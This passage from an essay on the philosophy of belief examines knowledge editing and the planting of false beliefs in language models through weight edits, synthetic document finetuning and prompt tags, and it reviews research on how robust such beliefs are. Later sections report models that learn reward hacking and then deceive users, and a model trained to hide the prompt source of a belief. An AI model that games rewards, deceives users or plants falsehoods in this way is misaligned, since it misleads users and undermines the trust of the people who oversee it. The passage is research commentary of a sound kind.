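The researchers search for a list v\* that would make the model say "Apple", and add a matrix Δ to the weights so that

(W + Δ) k = v\*.

The simplest such matrix is Δ = (v\* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk). For any other activations k′, it adds the same change multiplied by (k · k′)/(k · k). If k is (1, 0), then (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the change and (0, 1) gets none. The edit therefore affects any prompt that produces activations similar to those for "Chrome", whether or not the answer depends on the new fact. The answer to a question about which browsers Apple has developed does depend on the new fact, but the question begins with "Apple", which may produce quite different activations. AlphaEdit, one of the more careful editing methods, also restricts Δ to keep it from changing the output for a large sample of unrelated facts.

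### One edit, six questions

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether a model also changes its answers to related questions after one fact is edited. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the six kinds of question and the scores Park and colleagues report for AlphaEdit on 100 edits about well-known subjects.

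| Kind of question | Example | What should happen | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Answer becomes Carminowe | 1.000 |
| Logical consequence | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Answer becomes Prince | 0.210 |
| Two steps, starting from the edit | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Answer becomes Carminowe's profession | 0.482 |
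| Two steps, ending with the edit | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Answer becomes Carminowe | 0.000 |
| Other answers to the same question | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Tyka Nelson stays | 1.000 |
| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | Answer stays the same | 0.597 |

Park and colleagues don't name the model next to these scores, but it was probably Llama 3 8B, which they used for most of their further experiments. They followed the benchmark's standard procedure, which leaves out failed edits and questions that depend on facts the model got wrong before the edit. If they applied it fully, the model already had the second premise, for example that Prince founded Paisley Park Records.

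There is some reason to doubt this. Another editing method, MEMIT, scored 0.131 in the same test when the question used another name, whereas every method in the original study scored at least 86.8%. The two studies may have filtered their questions differently. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also warns that this procedure left between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits to score, depending on the model and method. A score of 0.000 could therefore rest on few questions.

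But Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) found a similar result in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. Two methods of editing weights scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on questions like the one about Paisley Park, using GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B. Scores aren't always this low, since Cohen and colleagues had measured 21.2% for MEMIT on GPT-2.

The order of the layers may explain why the two kinds of two-step question differ. In Llama 3, AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8 of 32. The question about the profession of Prince's sibling mentions Prince, so the edit can act early and later layers can look up the profession. The question about Paisley Park Records doesn't mention him. By the time the model has worked out that Prince founded the company, its computation may already have passed the edited layers. If so, the model should do much better when it can write "The founder is Prince" before it answers. The model may fail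 on the logical consequence for the same reason as in the reversal curse, since a question that begins with Carminowe doesn't produce the activations that trigger the edit.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from an edited LLaMA model. Only about a fifth were the old answer, while 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and the rest were wrong in some other way. So it would be misleading to say that these models still hold the old belief and merely repeat a new sentence.

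### What the prompt repairs

If a model fails because an edit to its weights doesn't affect its answer to the question, putting the new fact in the prompt should help. Cohen and colleagues tried this by beginning the question with "Imagine that ...". LLaMA's accuracy on logical consequences for well-known subjects was 57.2% with this prompt, compared with 22.0% after an edit to the weights. But another way of putting the fact in the prompt, tested by Cao and colleagues, scored 0.00 on questions like the one about Paisley Park and 0.05 or less when the question used another name for the subject. That kind of prompt may have tied the new fact too closely to its original wording.

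Even when a repair of this kind succeeds, we learn little about the edited state. If a model's standing beliefs are in its weights, as Chalmers suggests, a fact in the prompt gives it a new judgement to reason from and bypasses the belief we wanted to test. With Mrs. T, the fair test was to tell her that every assassinated person is dead *without* mentioning McKinley. The equivalent here is to edit the fact about Prince's sibling, put "Prince founded Paisley Park Records" in the prompt, and ask who the founder's sibling is. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of RippleEdits that supplies the intermediate fact in this way, and another that leaves out questions whose intermediate facts the model doesn't know.

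Missing premises matter when nobody filters the questions. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, point out that a model that has learned that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister still can't name the prime minister's sibling if it doesn't know who Starmer's siblings are. They tested a small Llama model on all the questions. With the new fact in its prompt, the model scored only 22.4% on questions whose answer didn't appear in that fact. Most of those failures must come from missing premises or weak reasoning, because the edit played no part in them. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) mainly used questions about popular subjects to make ignorance a less likely explanation.

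### Is it still the same belief?

Someone who classifies beliefs by their causal potential should be more reluctant to attribute the belief to an edited model than to Mrs. T. Her state would do everything it used to do if she regained her other beliefs. A model that passes the benchmark's filter already has the other beliefs, yet its edited state often fails to combine with them. So on this view, the edited state isn't the belief a person would have after learning the same fact.

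The models that fail two-step questions are harder to judge, because they can combine the facts when they can write out the steps. The verdict depends on whether writing counts as part of a model's reasoning. We don't usually say that someone who needs paper for long division has different beliefs about numbers from someone who can do it mentally.

If having a belief requires matching surrounding beliefs, the reversal curse is no reason to deny that GPT-4 believes Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, since it has plenty of related information about families and film stars. The case for belief is weaker after the Chrome edit, because much of the model's related information still fits the belief that Google developed Chrome. The edited model doesn't lack related information, as Paul did when he had almost nothing that bore on the meaning of his sentence about hydrogen, but some of that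 information conflicts with the new state.

A theory based on reference can easily explain the Chrome edit. The word "Chrome" still refers to the same browser, so the model has a false belief about that browser, however little it infers from that belief. The reversal curse is harder to explain. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" describe the same relation between the same people. If only reference matters, GPT-4 seems both to have this belief and to lack it. Fodor could separate the two by the form of the mental symbols, as he did with Oedipus's desires. Reference is less helpful in explaining the Daphne Barrington case, because she doesn't exist.

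### One belief or many?

Some newer editing methods get better results by working out an edit's consequences in advance. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it names David as Alice's father. ChainEdit applies the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, and queries the model for David's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", ChainEdit also edits in the fact that Alice's mother is Mary. Dong and colleagues found such rules by searching a large database for relations that often occur together, then kept the rules that a language model classified as generally true.

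With Llama 3 8B and MEMIT, this raised accuracy on logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%. Accuracy on two-step questions rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%, and the success rate of the original edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. These results are consistent with the method adding many separate facts instead of making one fact easier to reason with.

A new fact can also leave it unclear which other facts to add. As Dong and colleagues note, if two people become siblings, either could take on the other's father. RippleEdits involves a similar choice, since it requires Prince's mother to stay the same.

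Adding more facts can also corrupt neighbouring ones. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 63% of the related facts that should have changed, but corrupted 65% of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. The paper's own method plans the new fact and its consequences together, limits changes that might spill over, and rejects edits that seem likely to fail. It improved the measures of both wanted changes and unwanted corruption by at least 7%. But it still chooses a separate target for each consequence, so it also adds many facts, though in a more coordinated way.

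PropMEND comes closer to extending a single belief. It trains a second network to adjust an edit so that the model can answer questions that depend on the new fact, without anyone having to list the consequences of each new edit. PropMEND raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 9.2% before any edit to 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. In a further test about well-known places and organisations, it reached 64.0% for subjects and relations like those in its training, but only 17.7% when both were new. The second network may have learned to make only certain kinds of fact available for reasoning.

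Cao and colleagues leave the weights alone and change the activations whenever a separate detector identifies a question as concerning the edited fact. Their method scored 0.45 with GPT2-XL and 0.25 with Llama 2 on questions like the one about Paisley Park. But the edit itself worked only about 80% of the time, compared with at least 96% for the best method of editing weights. The scores may also partly reflect the detector's ability to link the fact to relevant questions, rather than the model's.

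One could test whether a method has created one belief or many by making a second edit. Suppose ChainEdit has taught a model that Alice's father is David and her mother is Mary. Researchers then change David's spouse from Mary to Jane, without running ChainEdit's rules again, and ask who Alice's mother is. If the model works out the answer from the fact about David, it should now answer "Jane". If it has stored a separate fact about Alice's mother, it will still answer "Mary".

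## Do planted beliefs hold up when the model is questioned?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted falsehoods in language models, then tested whether the models would rely on them in practical tasks and keep them when someone argued against them. RippleEdits tests neither. They measured what they call "belief depth", the degree to which a planted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. If a belief is deep, the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it under pressure, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

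### Twenty-four falsehoods

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and planted one falsehood at a time. The researchers sorted the falsehoods by how much of the model's existing knowledge they conflicted with. The cutoff in the table is the date the model's training data ends.

| Class | Number | Example | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
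| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

For each falsehood, Slocum and colleagues prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A single sentence leaves too many consequences open. For instance, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, someone has to decide whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

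Slocum and colleagues planted the falsehoods in three ways. For prompting, they had a language model write twenty persuasive instructions and used the one that worked best. For direct editing, they split the description of each falsehood into single-sentence claims and changed the model's weights with AlphaEdit. The third way was synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2025. A language model writes many news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the falsehood as true, and the researchers then train the target model further on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The documents for one falsehood cost about $80 to generate.

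### Smart ovens and finance degrees

One of the egregious falsehoods was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. To see whether a model would use this falsehood, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintenance. Maintenance spending depends on how quickly ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they get. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the falsehood or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

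Prompting and document training did well on such questions, but less well when egregious falsehoods were relevant to a practical task. Direct editing largely failed. In one case, the planted falsehood was that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the model trained on documents recommended it and cited the invented research. The edited model recommended a balance of subjects and didn't mention the research.

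When the total was held at 40,000 documents, a model trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but did much worse on the indirect ones. This makes the success of document training harder to interpret, because varied documents may help the model reason with a fact, or they may already contain many of the conclusions it is later asked to draw. The effect did extend beyond the wording of the training texts, since models trained on English documents endorsed the falsehoods just as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

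The high score for prompting alone is also awkward. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* raises this objection to an earlier set of tests for planted beliefs. Its author doesn't think a falsehood in the prompt makes a model believe it in the relevant sense, so a measure that scores prompting highly must be measuring something else.

### Arguing with the model

Prompting and document training gave different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and told it to answer from common sense and what it actually believed. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the falsehood. In a third, a second model argued against the falsehood for four turns.

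Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against, but the planted story was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that it had failed. In the debate, the opponent asked how such a narrow vote could have had immediate legal effects. The model trained on documents defended the result with details from the planted story, such as high turnout in rural counties. Across the 24 falsehoods, the claims planted by document training usually survived all three tests, except for some of the egregious ones. Prompted models often abandoned the planted claims.

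Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues also planted six of the falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that the beliefs may be robust, or that training may never have taught models to use their reasoning to question what they believe.

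A model could also pass many of these tests by pretending to hold the belief. To check this, the researchers compared the model trained on documents with an unmodified model told to pretend that the falsehood was true. They tested both in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle falsehoods and for events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often, which is good evidence that the trained model was not pretending in those two classes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that role-play remains a concern with planted beliefs, and that checking whether a model holds a planted belief is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes.

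When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, models with planted beliefs often accepted it. But for most of the falsehoods, an unmodified model gave up its genuine knowledge about as readily when shown a detailed false account. By the researchers' own standard, then, abandoning a belief because of a web page doesn't show that the belief was shallow.

### Two laws of gravity

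Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance r reduces the force to a quarter. One of the planted falsehoods changed r² to r³, which would reduce the force to an eighth. After document training, Llama used the cube when it solved physics problems. The false law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the false law, it marked the law as false.

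Llama had learned plenty of facts that conflict with an inverse cube law. For circular orbits, the length of a planet's year is proportional to r^1.5 under the real law and to r² under the planted one. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is, so its year should last about 27 earth years under the planted law. The real law gives about 11.9, which is the figure in any astronomy textbook.

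The model may have kept the two laws in separate fragments, so that a physics problem would bring up one and a request for criticism would bring up the other. Or it may have held the planted law with only moderate confidence. In the critique test, the model was told that the text came from another model with some false beliefs, which implied that it contained an error. The model might then have picked out the claim it was least sure of, even if it had relied on that claim to solve problems. Llama might also have accepted the law only for the purpose of solving problems, as a lawyer accepts that her client is innocent. The test with harmful consequences doesn't rule this out, because it showed a clear difference from pretending only for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, and the gravity law was neither.

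One could learn more by giving the model another physics problem right after its criticism. If it had changed its mind, it should now use the square. If it went back to the cube, that would suggest either fragments or acceptance, and raising the stakes might help distinguish the two.

All of these explanations allow the planted law to have the same content in both tasks. Llama could use the law to calculate forces and still reject it when it recognises it in a text. Another egregious falsehood, that sums like 2 + 2 have different answers in different places, is more of a problem, because it is hard to know what someone who accepted it would mean by "2" or "+". If a model failed to adopt it, that might be because the sentence had no clear content.

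### Can a probe find the planted facts?

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal states, using 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the planted beliefs. They counted a planted belief as successful only if the probe labelled the falsehood true and the original truth false. Prompting and document training both met this standard in most cases, but not for the most egregious falsehoods.

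A harder test used probes trained to find planted falsehoods. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other subjects with no planted facts. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. After document training, the probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

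In their summary, Slocum and colleagues take a high error rate in the probes as a sign that the model genuinely believes the planted facts. They acknowledge that a low error rate is weaker evidence of disbelief, because a probe can detect a planted falsehood without detecting any disbelief. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and one probe seemed to rely partly on features for what is normal or conventional. It also relied on a feature for hypothetical scenarios, which is more troubling because a model might represent a planted fact as a supposition rather than as true.

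### A model that believes what the tag says

Document training takes a separate run for each falsehood. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed inside a tag in its prompt. They created about 10,000 falsehoods and had language models write documents that treated each one as true. During training, every document followed a tag containing its falsehood. They then put a new falsehood in the tag and questioned the model.

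An answer counted as belief only if the model relied on the falsehood and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen falsehoods, the reported belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 falsehoods and 0.86 after 10,000, so most of the rise came from the first 100. An appendix gives somewhat lower rates for answers that never cited the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 falsehoods and 0.76 after 4,000. The higher figures may therefore include some answers that cited the prompt.

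This differs from teaching a model the consequences of particular facts, because the new falsehoods were not in the training data. The model seems to have learned a general way of treating whatever is in the tag. Given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, a Qwen model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. When told in a question that Apple was founded in Cupertino in 1976 according to its own history, OLMo, a model from another family, made up a 2006 rebranding to explain the confusion.

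The beliefs were weaker when a user pushed back, first by asking whether the model was sure, because reliable sources disagreed, and then by saying that reference works stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the falsehood at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained with tags. Models trained on documents about one falsehood kept asserting it more often. After training on 1,000 or more falsehoods, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of unseen ones, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that this model was mostly following the tag.

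To test whether Qwen3-8B internally represented the falsehoods as false, they used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. They applied it just after the model had read the tag and counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

| Model | What was in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
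|---|---|---|
| Original | A true fact | 0.007 |
| Original | A falsehood | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one falsehood | That falsehood | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one falsehood | A different falsehood | 0.324 |
| Trained with tags | A true fact | 0.010 |
| Trained with tags | A falsehood | 0.013 |

In the model trained with tags, the count was almost the same for false and true facts. But the training also reduced the count for false statements *outside* the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may have made the model less likely to register falsehoods in its prompt in general. The lens also didn't predict which falsehoods this model would keep when challenged. A low count isn't enough to show belief, since people reading a novel don't usually think "false" at every sentence.

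### Coaching for the test

Sutradhar and Roger then tried to stop the model from citing the tag. They used reinforcement learning to reward answers that treated the falsehood as true and never named the tag or the prompt as its source. This training raised the proportion of falsehoods that survived push-back from 47% to 55%. It also made the belief rate harder to trust, because the researchers had trained the model to do well on almost exactly what they were measuring. They warn that the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the falsehood any more than before.

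Some of their failed attempts show how this can happen. In one, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0. In another, 17% of the responses that earned the reward weren't genuine cases of belief.

A nurse could coach Mrs. T in the same way, by teaching her to answer "dead" whenever anyone asked about McKinley. She would do better in Stich's interview, but her answer would no longer show whether she understood what had happened to him. Testing that would take a question the nurse hadn't prepared her for. The lens is useful to Sutradhar and Roger as this kind of test because they didn't train the model against it. After the reinforcement learning, falsehoods with a higher falsity count were less likely to survive push-back, though the correlation was only moderate.

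### Firmness is not content

A person can give up a belief in response to a good argument without the belief's content ever having changed. Suppose a geologist believes that a cliff is limestone, but gives up the belief when a colleague puts acid on the rock and it doesn't fizz. The belief she gave up was still that the cliff is limestone, which is why the result counted against it. Mrs. T's case is almost the reverse, because she kept asserting her sentence through every question but, in most people's view, had lost the belief.

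Two people can draw the same inference from the same evidence, yet only one of them gives up the belief, because they started with different levels of confidence. Suppose two geologists think a cliff is limestone, one with 75% confidence (odds of 3 to 1) and the other with 99% (99 to 1). Both know that a failed acid test is ten times as likely if the cliff isn't limestone. After the test fails, the first geologist's odds drop to 3 to 10, or 23% confidence, while the second's drop to 99 to 10, or 91%.

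A third person is 99% sure that the cliff is limestone but doesn't know that acid has anything to do with limestone, so she is still 99% sure after the test. In a debate she would look like the firmest believer of the three, but only because she can't see why the objection matters. A high score for robustness may therefore come from a missing inference. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out facts that contradicted a planted belief, models trained on documents often replied vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding. The models might have been very confident or might not have grasped the contradiction.

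Li and colleagues count two states as the same belief only if they respond alike to new evidence, so by their criterion the first two geologists would have different beliefs. This criterion is useful for comparing how models will behave. But as an account of what someone believes, it oddly implies that a geologist who becomes surer that the cliff is limestone no longer has the same belief about it.

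Belief depth seems to largely measure how strongly the model is committed to a claim. The best evidence is that depth depended on how plausible the falsehood was before training. The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in most of the measures. More plausible falsehoods also took fewer distinct documents to plant. We should expect this of confidence, since it takes more evidence to convince someone of an unlikely claim. The pattern would be surprising if depth mainly measured content, because baking a cake at 450°F is no harder to understand than concrete that absorbs methane.

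The indirect questions about ovens and finance degrees come closer to testing a belief's content, at least if inferences determine that content. They also depend on surrounding beliefs, because a model that knew nothing about how ovens wear out couldn't use the baking temperature to estimate a maintenance budget. Llama already had most of the related knowledge before the researchers planted anything, so they didn't need to test for it separately.

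Planting a falsehood can disturb unrelated beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones like a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. After training on documents about a single falsehood, the average was 0.343, and with the tag method it was 0.116. The models remained confident that real things were real. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training also makes true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. If a belief's identity depends partly on the beliefs around it, a planted belief may differ from an ordinary one partly because planting it changed the rest of the model.

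### What the model learns next

A state's causal potential also includes its effects on later learning, which the usual depth tests don't measure. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested these effects with reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in a task to score well without solving it. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in other ways, such as deceiving users. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case can prevent the other bad behavior. Jose and Stastny tested whether a planted belief could also prevent it.

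Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then did well on tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, describing hacking favourably, applying the idea in related contexts, and maintaining it in debate. After further training on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others. The instruction kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

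Planted documents can affect later learning in the intended way. Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and a model that then learned to cheat gave more answers that judged actions this way. The original model did not strongly associate the two, but it probably already associated cheating with bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny suggest that adding a new association is easier than overriding an old one.

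The result comes from one model and one set of coding problems, and the planted claim was partly a value judgement, unlike a factual claim about cakes or Kansas. Even so, someone who classifies beliefs by their causal potential should hesitate to say that this model shared a belief with a person who sincerely thinks reward hacking is harmless. Both would defend the claim in an argument, but learning to cheat at coding presumably wouldn't make the person more willing to deceive people. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misbehaviour while teaching it to speak well of hacking.
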